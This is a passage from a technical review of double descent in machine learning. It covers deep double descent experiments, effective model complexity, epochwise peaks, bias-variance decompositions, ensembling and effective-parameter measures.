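The 2018 experiments used neural networks with a single hidden layer and small datasets, so it was unclear whether deeper networks behave the same way. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found peaks in the test error of several deep networks. They also found that the error can peak during a single training run and can rise when the training set grows.

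### Wider image and translation networks

They tested two image networks and the Transformer. One image network was ResNet18, which has 18 layers. The other was a plainer network with five layers, four of them convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. They trained the Transformers to translate German into English and English into French. They enlarged all the networks without adding layers. In the image networks they widened every layer in proportion, and in the Transformers they lengthened the vectors that represent words and widened the other layers to match.

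Nakkiran and colleagues trained the networks for a long time so that any network capable of fitting its data would do so. The ResNets made 4,000 passes through the training images. Most of the five-layer networks took 500,000 steps, which is about 1,280 passes through CIFAR-10, and the Transformers took 80,000 steps. Most of the image networks had no weight decay or other explicit regularization. In many of the image experiments, the researchers added label noise by giving each training label a fixed chance, of up to 20 percent, of being replaced by a random wrong one, which stayed the same throughout training.

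With 10 or 20 percent label noise, test error peaked for both image networks on CIFAR-10 and for the ResNets on CIFAR-100. The peak came at the width where the training error first got close to zero. More noise, more examples and data augmentation all make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks. This is good evidence that the peak occurs at the interpolation threshold rather than at a fixed width.

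Without added noise, the results were mixed:

| Task | Network | As the network grows | During training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | plateau | no peak |
| CIFAR-10 | five layers, stochastic gradient descent | no peak | no peak |
| CIFAR-10 | five layers, Adam | peak | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | peak | no peak |
| CIFAR-100 | five layers, stochastic gradient descent | peak | no peak |
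| Translation | Transformer | peak | no peak |

Adam is a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The test error stopped improving near the threshold and improved again in wider networks. Adding noise turned this plateau into a peak. OpenAI, where some of the work took place, wrote in its summary that without added noise the peak is "smaller and easy to miss".

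### Effective model complexity

The number of parameters does not tell us where these peaks will be, because the threshold also depends on the labels, the data augmentation and the length of training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure of size. A training procedure $T$ includes the network, the optimizer and the number of steps. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

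$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,m:\ \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } m \text{ examples}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\}.$$

For random Fourier features, this is the number of features. Deep networks have no such formula, so finding the value requires training on datasets of different sizes.

Their generalized double descent hypothesis compares this number with $n$, the number of training examples. If the effective complexity is well below or well above $n$, any change to the procedure that raises it should lower the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the complexity may lower or increase the test error. Widening the network and training it for longer both raise the complexity, so either can take a procedure through this critical region.

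Unlike older measures of capacity, this one accounts for label noise and training time, both of which affect where the error peaks. The VC dimension, for example, depends only on the family of functions, so neither factor changes it.

But Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way of choosing the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and used 0.1. This choice matters when labels are noisy. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a network that predicts every true label has a training error of 0.1, so it counts as fitting its data even though it has fit none of the wrong labels.

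They also did not define "well below" or "well above", and the width of the critical region depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they did not fully understand. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It allows the error to rise or fall inside the critical region, so the whole rising arm of the textbook U-shaped curve has to lie there. Only a rise outside the region would count against the hypothesis, and nobody can say in advance where the region ends.

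### When more data makes a model worse

Adding training examples can also move a model through the critical region, this time from the overparameterized side, and can increase its error on the way. For a linear regression with 100 independent features, a signal strength of 5 and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give an excess error of about 3.5 with 50 examples. The error rises to 10.5 with 90 examples, because the model is now close to its threshold, and falls to 1.0 with 200.

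Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect in Transformers that translated German into English, with no added noise. They trained networks on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples. The larger dataset generally gave a lower test loss, but fitting it required a larger network, so the peak also moved toward larger networks. At some intermediate sizes this shift outweighed the benefit of more data, and networks trained on 4.5 times as much data did worse.

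The effect was milder in the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. At some widths near the threshold, training on four times as many images did not change the test error, though it helped both narrower and wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no case in which more data raised the test error if they stopped training at the best moment.

These results rule out two natural conjectures, as Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out in a blog post about the paper. One is that if a network of some width learns a task from $n$ examples, a network one unit wider will do at least as well. The other is that the same network will do at least as well with $n+1$ examples.

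### How much depends on label noise

The peaks were strongest with artificial label noise, but Nakkiran and colleagues argued that this noise only stands in for a mismatch between the model and the task, which could also arise with ordinary data. Suppose the wrong labels came from a fixed rule too complicated for any network of this kind to learn. The labels would not be random, and a perfect predictor would exist in principle. But they would affect the network as random labels do, so its error would peak in the same way. This is a thought experiment, but it agrees with linear regression, where features missing from the model act like noise.

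The peaks without added noise are weaker support than they seem, because some of the original labels are wrong. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, left CIFAR-100 out of their experiments because its labels are known to be much noisier and more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. Umar and colleagues found a very small peak on MNIST without added noise and attributed it to mislabelled digits. Translation data is similarly ambiguous, since most sentences have several good translations. CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. The five-layer network trained on it with Adam had a peak, and so did ResNets that Nakkiran and colleagues trained to withstand deliberately altered images, when tested on such images.

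Training on completely random labels isolates the damage that noise can do. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images labeled this way. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10 percent, for a test loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. Near the threshold, the average test loss of a single network was 8.659, because networks that had memorized random labels were also confident about new images.

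When Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled by a randomized form of gradient descent, the loss at the same width was 2.303. At 20 percent noise, single networks also had a peak, while the average had no pronounced one. This suggests that the peak is mostly due to variance. However, their sampling method also favoured small weights, so averaging was not the only difference. When they averaged ordinary networks at 20 percent noise, they needed at least 32 to stop the classification error from rising between two widths near the peak. With random labels, averaging 16 did not stop the rise in the loss.

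### A peak during training

The most surprising of the three forms appears when only the length of training changes. In a wide ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noise, the test error first fell, then rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could barely fit its data by the end of training had a U-shaped test error curve, and a small network's test error kept falling. The result held for three optimizers and several step-size schedules.

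This complicates early stopping, because someone who stops as soon as the test error begins to rise will miss the second fall. In some experiments with 10 percent noise, the error at the end of training was lower than the earlier minimum. But noise seems to be necessary, since Nakkiran and colleagues never saw this form of double descent without adding some.

Effective model complexity explains why the error might peak during training, since longer training lets a network fit more examples. It doesn't explain why the error should fall afterwards. In the minimum-norm account, a larger model does better because it has more exact fits to choose from, but longer training doesn't make the model larger.

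Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments on the Alignment Forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*. The same explanation would require gradient descent to memorize the noise in a way that predicts badly, then change the weights to memorize it in a way that predicts well, which Shah found implausible. Regularization could not be the reason either, because it acts throughout training rather than starting at the threshold.

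Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, replied that the set of networks training can reach grows with every step. At the threshold, he said, few of the reachable networks fit the data exactly, so gradient descent's bias toward certain networks has little effect. It has more effect later, when there are more such networks. Shah wanted to know how this would work step by step during training. Hubinger's reply doesn't answer that, because it doesn't explain why training would move a network that already fits its data to a better fit.

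### Parts that learn at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed that double descent over training time occurs because different parts of the solution take different amounts of time to learn. Each part has its own U-shaped error curve, and adding curves with minima at different times can produce two descents.

They proved this for linear regression with many more examples than features. Let feature $i$ have variance $\lambda_i$, true coefficient $\beta_i$ and step size $\eta_i$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero, the excess error is close to the sum over all features of

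$$U_i(t)=\lambda_i\beta_i^2\,(1-\eta_i\lambda_i)^{2t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1-(1-\eta_i\lambda_i)^t\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, which shrinks with time, and the second is the noise it has fitted, which grows. Both change faster when $\eta_i\lambda_i$ is large, so gradient descent learns features with a large variance first.

Suppose there are two features with $\lambda_i\beta_i^2=1$, and $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.5. For the fast feature $\eta_i\lambda_i$ is 0.1, and for the slow one it is 0.001. The formula gives:

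| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

By step 40 the model has overfitted the fast feature and learned little about the slow one. The error then falls as the model learns the slow feature, which is informative, but the error from overfitting the fast feature remains. If we make the slow feature's step size a hundred times larger, both curves reach their minimum at about step 10, where the excess error is only 0.67.

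Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same remedy on deep networks, using CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noise. In the five-layer network, the last layer learned much faster than the convolutional ones. Giving the last layer a smaller step size removed the peak and also lowered the best error reached during training. In ResNet18, the later layers learned faster, and slowing down the second half of the network removed the peak too. Their theorems don't cover these networks, but removing the peak by changing its supposed cause is stronger evidence for their explanation than a curve of the right shape.

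They concluded that the peak during training has a different cause from the peak over model size. In their linear model, the error rises and falls even though the model has far too few parameters to fit its data. They also found that the variance of the five-layer network kept rising during training, whereas in explanations of the model-size peak, the variance rises and then falls. Strictly, the experiments on networks don't contradict the generalized hypothesis, because it allows a peak near the threshold but doesn't require one. The linear model would contradict it, but Nakkiran and colleagues stated the hypothesis only for neural networks.

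Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derived formulas for a linear model with fast and slow features and compared them with a ResNet18 trained on noisy labels. The two models responded similarly to changes in weight decay. With strong weight decay, they learned the fast features without overfitting. Moderate weight decay produced a U-shaped curve, and weak weight decay produced two descents. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, offers a more abstract explanation based on gradient dynamics with two time scales.

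Stephenson and Lee identified further necessary conditions. The error rises in the middle of training only if the noise affects the features that the model learns early, and it falls later only if the features learned slowly are informative and fairly free of noise. In their linear model, these conditions produce a peak only when the number of features is similar to the number of examples, a restriction that Heckel and Yilmaz's model doesn't have.

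They then trained ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10, ten times for each combination of width and noise. The peak first appeared at about 2.5 percent label noise, in the wider networks. At higher noise levels, up to 10 percent, the second fall in error did not go below the first minimum, so stopping early was still best. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a lower final error at 10 percent noise, but they used Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent. Stephenson and Lee also ran a test with 20 percent noise in which they reduced the images to the 100 directions in which they vary most. This removed the slow features and, with them, the peak, but it also made the networks less accurate.

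### Which labels a network learns first

A network may also learn some training examples faster than others. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent label noise, and tracked the correct and wrong labels separately. For the first 100 passes, the largest network learned only the correct labels. It then learned the wrong ones while the test loss rose, and from about pass 7,000 the test loss fell again.

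The two smaller networks eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time within a million passes, so fitting the noise is not enough to cause a second fall. In all three networks, the hidden units came to respond differently to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class, which could let a network memorize the wrong labels without disturbing its other predictions. But the network with four hidden layers, which showed no second fall, separated the two groups of images about as well as the largest network. Kubo and colleagues consider the mechanism unsettled.

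Networks do not always learn correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Early in training, these networks memorized wrong labels slightly faster than they learned correct ones. They saw the same order on MNIST, and think it arises because they used the whole dataset at every step, which gave each wrong label more influence on the weights than each correct one.

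They also found that error peaked as network width increased, with several optimizers and types of unit. Past the peak, wider networks generally predicted as well or better. Even with 80 percent of the labels wrong, the networks had learned the rule for addition. Their hidden units represented numbers as waves, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The rest of the weights mainly stored the noise, which hid the rule in the full network.

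A network that must treat the two numbers being added identically gives 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. If random labels differ between the two, the network can't memorize them however wide it is, so it never reaches an interpolation threshold on such labels.

### How far the pattern extends

Some readers of the forum post doubted that these experiments showed much about ordinary practice. One commenter thought double descent should be treated as a plausible hypothesis, not as a fact about modern machine learning. The image results depended heavily on added noise, and many of the ResNets were narrower than the standard one. Another commenter found it suspicious that experiments on networks varied only the width, which is true of all three kinds of network in the 2019 paper. Shah accepted that the effect was real, but noted that even the largest version of the language model GPT-2 underfitted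 its data.

Later work on other kinds of data has given mixed results. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. The peak during training appeared when the classes were as unequal in size as in the simulation, but not when they were equal. The paper suggests that unequal classes change how fast the network learns individual features. But the unequal dataset was also almost nine times as large (7 million events against 800,000), so its size may have contributed to the peak.

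Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, studied four neural network models that predict the time until an event such as death or relapse. In the two models that treat time as continuous, the test loss fell a second time beyond the threshold, though only weakly in one. In both, it stayed above the minimum that smaller models reached. In the two models that divide time into intervals, the loss dipped briefly after the threshold and then rose sharply.

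Liu and colleagues trace this to the loss functions. With squared error, a large enough model can reach zero training loss with coefficients of moderate size. Most losses used for survival data approach their lowest value only as the coefficients grow without limit, so even a larger model may have no exact fit with small coefficients.

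## Bias and variance measured in neural networks

A plot of test error shows only the total of bias and variance, so it can't show which of them causes a peak. Formulas separate the two for linear regression, but for neural networks researchers have to measure them by training the same kind of network on several training sets and comparing the predictions.

### Estimating bias and variance from one dataset

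Researchers usually have only one dataset, but they can estimate bias and variance by splitting it randomly in half and training a copy of the network on each half. Suppose the right answer for a new input is 1, and the two copies predict 0.9 and 0.5. The variance estimate is half the squared difference between the predictions, or 0.08, and it is correct on average. The mean squared error of the two copies is 0.13, and subtracting the variance estimate leaves 0.05 as the estimate of the squared bias. An estimate from a single input is very rough, so researchers average over thousands of test examples and several random splits. The bias estimate also includes any noise in the test answers.

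The drawback is that each copy trains on only half the data. The bootstrap avoids this by drawing each training set at random with replacement from the full dataset, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all.

### The evidence from 1992

Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They drew 50 training sets of 200 digits for most network sizes, but only ten for the largest network, which had 24 hidden units. They reported the trend they expected, that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". But variance dipped in the largest networks, which they attributed to difficulties with convergence and perhaps to stopping the training early.

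In a thesis, Neal re-examined the plots from Geman et al. (1992) and found that variance dips across roughly the last two-thirds of the digit graph. In the artificial task with clean labels, variance fell between 7 and 15 hidden units. Neal concluded that there had never been strong evidence for a bias-variance tradeoff in neural networks as the number of parameters varies.

The digit experiment is also hard to interpret because Geman and colleagues chose the best stopping time separately for each network size, so size and training time changed together. With 256 pixels per digit, a network with $H$ hidden units had $267H + 10$ parameters, and an exact fit had to match 2,000 numbers. By the parameter count that Belkin and colleagues used in 2018, the interpolation threshold would be at seven or eight hidden units, about where the variance began to fall. Early stopping makes this comparison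 rough, but Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also regard the drop in variance as early evidence of double descent.

### Variance that falls with width

When Neal, Mittal and colleagues wrote *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), they knew of no published measurements of bias and variance in neural networks since 1992. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using 50 bootstrap training sets for each width. They added no regularization and generally kept training long after the networks classified every training example correctly. Both bias and variance fell as the networks widened.

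The same happened with just 100 MNIST digits, but only when Neal and colleagues tuned the step size for each width. With one fixed step size, the bias no longer fell steadily. They also trained 100 networks at each of several widths to fit 80 noisy points from a sine wave. The curves from networks with 10,000 hidden units resembled each other much more than those from networks with 15, the opposite of what the textbook account of highly flexible models would suggest.

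These experiments focused on large networks. Some of the graphs also have a hump in variance at small widths, but Neal and colleagues did not connect it to double descent. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) made that connection in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*.

One experiment measured bias and variance in ResNet34, an image network with 34 layers, by training copies on halves of CIFAR-10 with 25,000 images each. Three random splits gave six copies at each width, from 2 to 64, where 16 is the standard width. Training used squared error, so that the usual decomposition into bias and variance would apply, and weight decay. Bias fell steadily as width increased, while variance rose and then fell. Dividing the data in two and repeating the measurement on each part gave results that differed by 0.6 percent for bias and 3 percent for variance. The same two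 curves appeared with two other image architectures, and with simple networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

The result concerns width. Deeper ResNets had lower bias but slightly higher variance, and Neal and colleagues also found that variance followed a different trend when they varied depth instead of width.

### Three shapes from the same two curves

A falling bias and a humped variance can add up to several different curves. The invented numbers below use the same bias throughout and multiply the variance by two or by ten:

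| Network size | Bias | Variance | Total | Total with twice the variance | Total with ten times the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

With the original variance, total error falls steadily. Doubling the variance produces double descent, and multiplying it by ten produces a single hump. Total error rises only where variance grows faster than bias shrinks.

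Yang and colleagues most often saw test error fall steadily as they widened their networks, because bias was usually much larger than variance. This would explain why researchers could widen networks for years without noticing a peak.

The single hump appeared with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Cross-entropy needs a different bias-variance decomposition, and the estimates overstated the bias and understated the variance. Each of these networks was also trained on only 10,000 images, so the loss was not the only change.

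Double descent appeared when some of the training images had random labels. Two copies of a network trained on different halves of the data then learn different wrong labels, so their predictions disagree more and the variance rises. Averaging the predictions cancels much of this disagreement, so the bias changes less. In linear regression, the variance is proportional to the noise and the bias doesn't depend on it at all. The same reasoning fits the deep networks of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which label noise turned a plateau in test error into a peak.

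The measurements don't explain why variance falls again, which Yang and colleagues call the "main unexplained mystery". They suspect that regularization becomes more effective in wide networks. To study the hump mathematically, they analysed a linear network with $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units, whose first layer stays at its random starting weights. With unlimited noise-free data and almost no penalty on the weights, the network captures the part of the true coefficients that lies in $p$ random directions. If $\gamma = p/d$ is at most 1 and the signal strength is 1, then

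$$\text{error}=1-\gamma,\qquad \text{bias}=(1-\gamma)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\gamma(1-\gamma).$$

The average prediction contains a share $\gamma$ of every true coefficient, which determines the bias. The rest of the error is variance, all from the random first layer. This variance is largest at $p=d/2$, but the network can't represent the true function until $p=d$. Variance therefore need not peak at the interpolation threshold, and in this model its increase never makes the total error rise.

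### Why some theories find a peak in bias

In several mathematical analyses, bias also peaks at the threshold. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari found this in 2019 for models with random features, which seems to contradict the steadily falling bias that Yang and colleagues measured. The results differ mostly because the two groups average over different things when they calculate bias. Mei and Montanari average only over label noise, holding the training inputs and random features fixed, and count the remaining error as bias. If the labels contain no noise, there is nothing to average over, so the whole error counts as bias, including its peak.

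The earlier example of linear regression with 100 training examples and 200 independent features shows how much the definition matters. With the training inputs fixed, the bias was 2.5 and the variance 1.0. When the inputs also vary, each training set provides information about a different half of the directions in the space of coefficients, so averaging over many training sets gives half of every true coefficient. The bias falls to a quarter of the signal strength of 5, or 1.25. The variance rises to 2.25, and the total is still 3.5.

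d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separated the sources of randomness in the random-feature model. They found that Mei and Montanari's bias peaks because it includes variance from the random features, which play the part of a network's starting weights. Without that variance, the bias is finite at the threshold and stays constant beyond it when there is almost no regularization. The second fall in test error then comes entirely from lower variance.

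The variance can be divided in more than one way. Neal and colleagues averaged the predictions of differently initialized networks for each training set. They called the variation between these averages the variance due to sampling, and the remainder the variance due to optimization. As width grew, the variance due to sampling levelled off and the variance due to optimization fell.

Adlam and Pennington object that reversing the order of averaging can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the training set and the starting weights each contribute a random factor of +1 or −1, and the prediction is the product of the two factors. Averaging over starting weights first gives zero for every training set, so Neal and colleagues' method would attribute all of the variance to optimization. Averaging over training sets first gives zero for every choice of starting weights, so the reversed order would attribute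 all of it to sampling. In fact, the variance comes from the interaction between the training set and the starting weights.

Adlam and Pennington therefore gave the interaction its own term. They proved that, in random feature models without regularization, only interactions between the training data and the starting weights grow without limit at the threshold. One of these interactions is present even when the labels have no noise, and another appears when they do, so label noise worsens the peak but isn't necessary for it. With this division, bias never rises as the network gets wider.

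Their theorem covers random features and one kind of regression task, and bias can behave differently elsewhere. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates bias and variance for a simplified version of the models behind many image generators. In one setting the bias falls steadily with size, but in another it reaches a minimum, rises again and levels off. Simulations gave the same two patterns.

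### Averaging networks as a test

If the peak comes from variance, averaging the predictions of many networks should shrink it. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. In Adlam and Pennington's formulas, using an ensemble of $K$ networks divides the interaction terms by $K$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging over $K$ independent training sets also divides these terms by $K$.

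Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to the ten directions in which they vary most. The error of single networks peaked at the threshold and then fell slowly as width increased. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks gave a nearly flat error beyond the threshold, so most of the benefit of extra width seems to come from reducing the variation between networks.

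d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 images simplified in the same way. When they kept the weights close to their starting values, the error of the ensemble was again roughly flat beyond the threshold. When the weights could move further, it dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) also notes that an ensemble can do best at a finite width. For a fixed computing budget, Geiger and colleagues recommend averaging several networks just beyond the threshold instead of training one very large network.

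A peak that remains after ensembling can still be due to variance. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero always reaches the same minimum-norm solution, so averaging repeated runs on the same data changes nothing. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) studies a random-feature model with two peaks, one where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions and another where it equals the number of parameters. Ensembling reduces the second peak but not the first, which comes entirely from label noise, because all the networks in an ensemble are trained on the same noisy labels.

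In Cheng and Spiegel's 2026 experiments, a more recent version of this test, the average over many sampled networks had no pronounced peak. Their theory comes from universal compression, the study of how compactly one can encode data without knowing its source. The higher the probability a prediction gives the right answer, the shorter the code for that answer can be, so excess test loss corresponds to wasted code length.

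A single network's excess loss is provably at most the sum of four terms. The first depends on how far the truth lies outside the family of networks, and the second is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the best parameters. The third depends on the prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each setting of the weights before training. The fourth is the extra loss from using one best-fitting network instead of an average over all plausible ones.

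The unavoidable part of the loss can't fall when the family of networks grows, so it doesn't explain a second descent. With completely random labels, a network can make the best possible prediction by setting its final weights to zero, so the mismatch with the truth is zero. Single networks still had a large peak on these labels, so Cheng and Spiegel conclude that relying on one best-fitting network is a major contributor to the peak.

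That supports the variance account, although they did not estimate the four terms directly. The peak that remained when they averaged 16 ordinary networks is not strong evidence against this account. In Adlam and Pennington's model, an ensemble of that size would still leave a sixteenth of the interaction variance. The shared wrong labels may also have contributed to the peak, and averaging more networks trained on the same labels would not remove their contribution.

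## Whether the peak survives regularization and other ways of counting complexity

An average of 16 networks has 16 times as many parameters as one network, but its predictions vary less from one training set to another. Adding parameters can therefore make a model steadier, so double descent may be an artifact of using the parameter count to measure complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue this for the 2018 experiments with trees, boosting and random features. In their view, each of those experiments increases one kind of complexity before the peak and another after it, and the classical picture holds for each kind separately.

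### Two ways of adding parameters

Trees are the simplest case. The 2018 forest curve added leaves to a single tree until it was fully grown, and then added more trees. Curth and colleagues reproduced the curve on 10,000 MNIST digits and then varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. For a fixed number of trees, the test error followed a U-shape or levelled off as the trees gained leaves. For a fixed number of leaves, adding trees lowered the error and never raised it. They could move or remove the peak by adding trees earlier. Boosting behaved similarly.

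Linear regression is harder to analyze this way because the procedure doesn't change at the interpolation threshold; each step just adds another feature, a random wave. But the number of coefficients that the data determine stops growing there. The principal components of a dataset are the directions in which its inputs vary most, ranked by how much they vary. With $n$ examples and more than $n$ features, there are only $n$ such directions, and Curth and colleagues show that the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on all $n$ of them. A model with 15,000 features and 10,000 examples therefore fits 10,000 coefficients, just like a model with 10,000 features. The other 5,000 features only improve the directions to which those coefficients apply.

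The number of components used in the fit and the number of excess features can be varied separately. In experiments on digits, using more components produced the U-shaped curve, while adding excess features only lowered the error. Alternating between the two produced several peaks. Error also fell a second time in models that never fit their training data exactly, so Curth and colleagues conclude that the second descent is not inherently tied to the interpolation threshold.

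This describes well why error falls, and it agrees with the account based on singular values, since the excess features strengthen the weakest directions. But the forest curve is an artifact of the choice to plot leaves first and trees second. The regression peak at $p=n$ requires no such choice, because it appears whenever someone keeps adding random features and takes the minimum-norm solution.

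### Effective parameters

To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues treat them as smoothers, methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)\,y_i.$$

For any set of $m$ inputs, they define the effective number of parameters as

$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x_j)^2.$$

Nearest-neighbour prediction gives each of its $k$ neighbours a weight of $1/k$, so the effective number of parameters is $n/k$, or 20 with 100 examples and five neighbours. For ordinary least squares below the threshold, the formula gives exactly $p$ at the training inputs. Statisticians had long used the formula at the training inputs, and Curth and colleagues extended it to new ones.

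The extension matters because a model that fits its data exactly predicts each training answer from that answer alone. The effective number of parameters therefore stays at $n$ at the training inputs, however large the model becomes, but it can fall at new inputs.

The earlier example with 40 training examples and features drawn at random from 100 relevant ones shows the difference. The sum of the squared weights, multiplied by the noise variance, is the variance of the prediction, so the formulas of Belkin and colleagues also give the effective number at new inputs:

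| Features | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, new inputs | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 16 | 28 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 30 | 133 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 40 | 178 | 3.04 |
| 70 | 40 | 55 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.67 |

The error peaks near 40 features. If we plot it instead against the effective number of parameters at new inputs, it rises with that number on both sides of the threshold, and the peak moves to the far right of the graph. Curth and colleagues found the same effect in the tree, boosting and random-feature experiments, where the replotted points from beyond the threshold lay on U-shaped curves.

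Some of this folding is built into the measure, because the effective number is the variance in other units, so any peak caused by variance must end up at the right-hand end. The effective number is also hard to interpret as a count of parameters, since it reaches 1,600 for a model with 42 features. It also doesn't determine the error. The models with 16 and 100 features have nearly the same effective number, but the larger one has less than half the error because it has all the relevant information.

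These properties limit the measure's use for prediction. Computing it requires a fitted model and some new inputs, but not their correct answers. Curth and colleagues suggest using it to choose among models that all have zero training error, and give a boosting example in which it helped identify good settings. That could be useful where labelled test data are scarce. But for trees and boosting, the weights depend on the training answers, so the larger model has to be fitted before its effective number can be calculated. In linear regression, the weights depend only on the inputs and can be computed in advance, but they can be used to calculate only how sensitive the model will be to noise, not how much of the signal it will miss.

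Curth and colleagues also offer a new reason why statisticians missed the second fall. Much of the classical theory measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the answers. A model that fits the training data exactly repeats the old noise at those inputs, so its expected squared error is the old noise variance plus the new, or $2\sigma^2$, however many features it has.

### The dispute over forests

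In *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, Buschjäger and Morik (2021) had already objected to counting all the leaves in a forest. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels. For a weighted average of models, a known theorem bounds the gap between training and test error using the weighted average of the models' complexities. Adding similar trees to a forest does not increase that average, so they argued that the horizontal axis should show average tree size.

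They trained forests of 256 trees on five public datasets, varying the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. As the limit rose, test error fell steadily on four datasets and showed slight overfitting on the fifth. Single trees followed a U-shaped curve on four of the five. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) had made a similar objection a year earlier, calling the second fall in error an artifact because adding trees strengthens regularization instead of making the fitted function more complex.

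The critics are right about the shape of the forest curve, but Rademacher complexity did not explain why forests beat single trees. On four of the five datasets, the trees in the forest had a higher estimated complexity than the single tree, partly because random restrictions on their splits made them grow larger. Buschjäger and Morik also built a forest that imitated an overfitted tree but did not overfit as it grew, and a single tree that imitated a good forest but still overfitted. They concluded that complexity doesn't predict a forest's performance. The effective number at new inputs is a better predictor, since it falls as trees are added. Despite the critics' objection, in 2026 Cheng and Spiegel still counted random forests among the standard models for studying double descent.

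### What remains for deep networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out. The width experiments on ResNets and Transformers add parameters in only one way, so the objection to the forest curve doesn't apply to them. Widening a network might still do two things at once, as adding random features does, and Curth and colleagues suggest looking for such hidden axes. They also point out that the effective dimensionality used by Maddox and colleagues falls beyond the threshold in some image networks but not in linear regression, so it can't be a common axis for both.

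The classical curve can still hold if complexity means something like the effective number of parameters. The classical advice to keep a network well below the size needed for an exact fit is harder to defend. People chose the number of units and weights before training, so a measure of complexity they could calculate only afterwards would not have helped them choose.

### Tuning the penalty

Most of the sharp peaks come from models with little or no regularization. Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared training error, choosing the coefficients $b$ that minimize

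$$\|y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\|b\|^2.$$

The minimum-norm solution is the limit as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues asked what happens to the peak if $\lambda$ always has its best value.

For independent Gaussian features with equal variance, the expected excess error is the average over training sets of a sum with one term per direction:

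$$\frac{\lambda^2 r^2/p+\sigma^2 s_i^2}{(s_i^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

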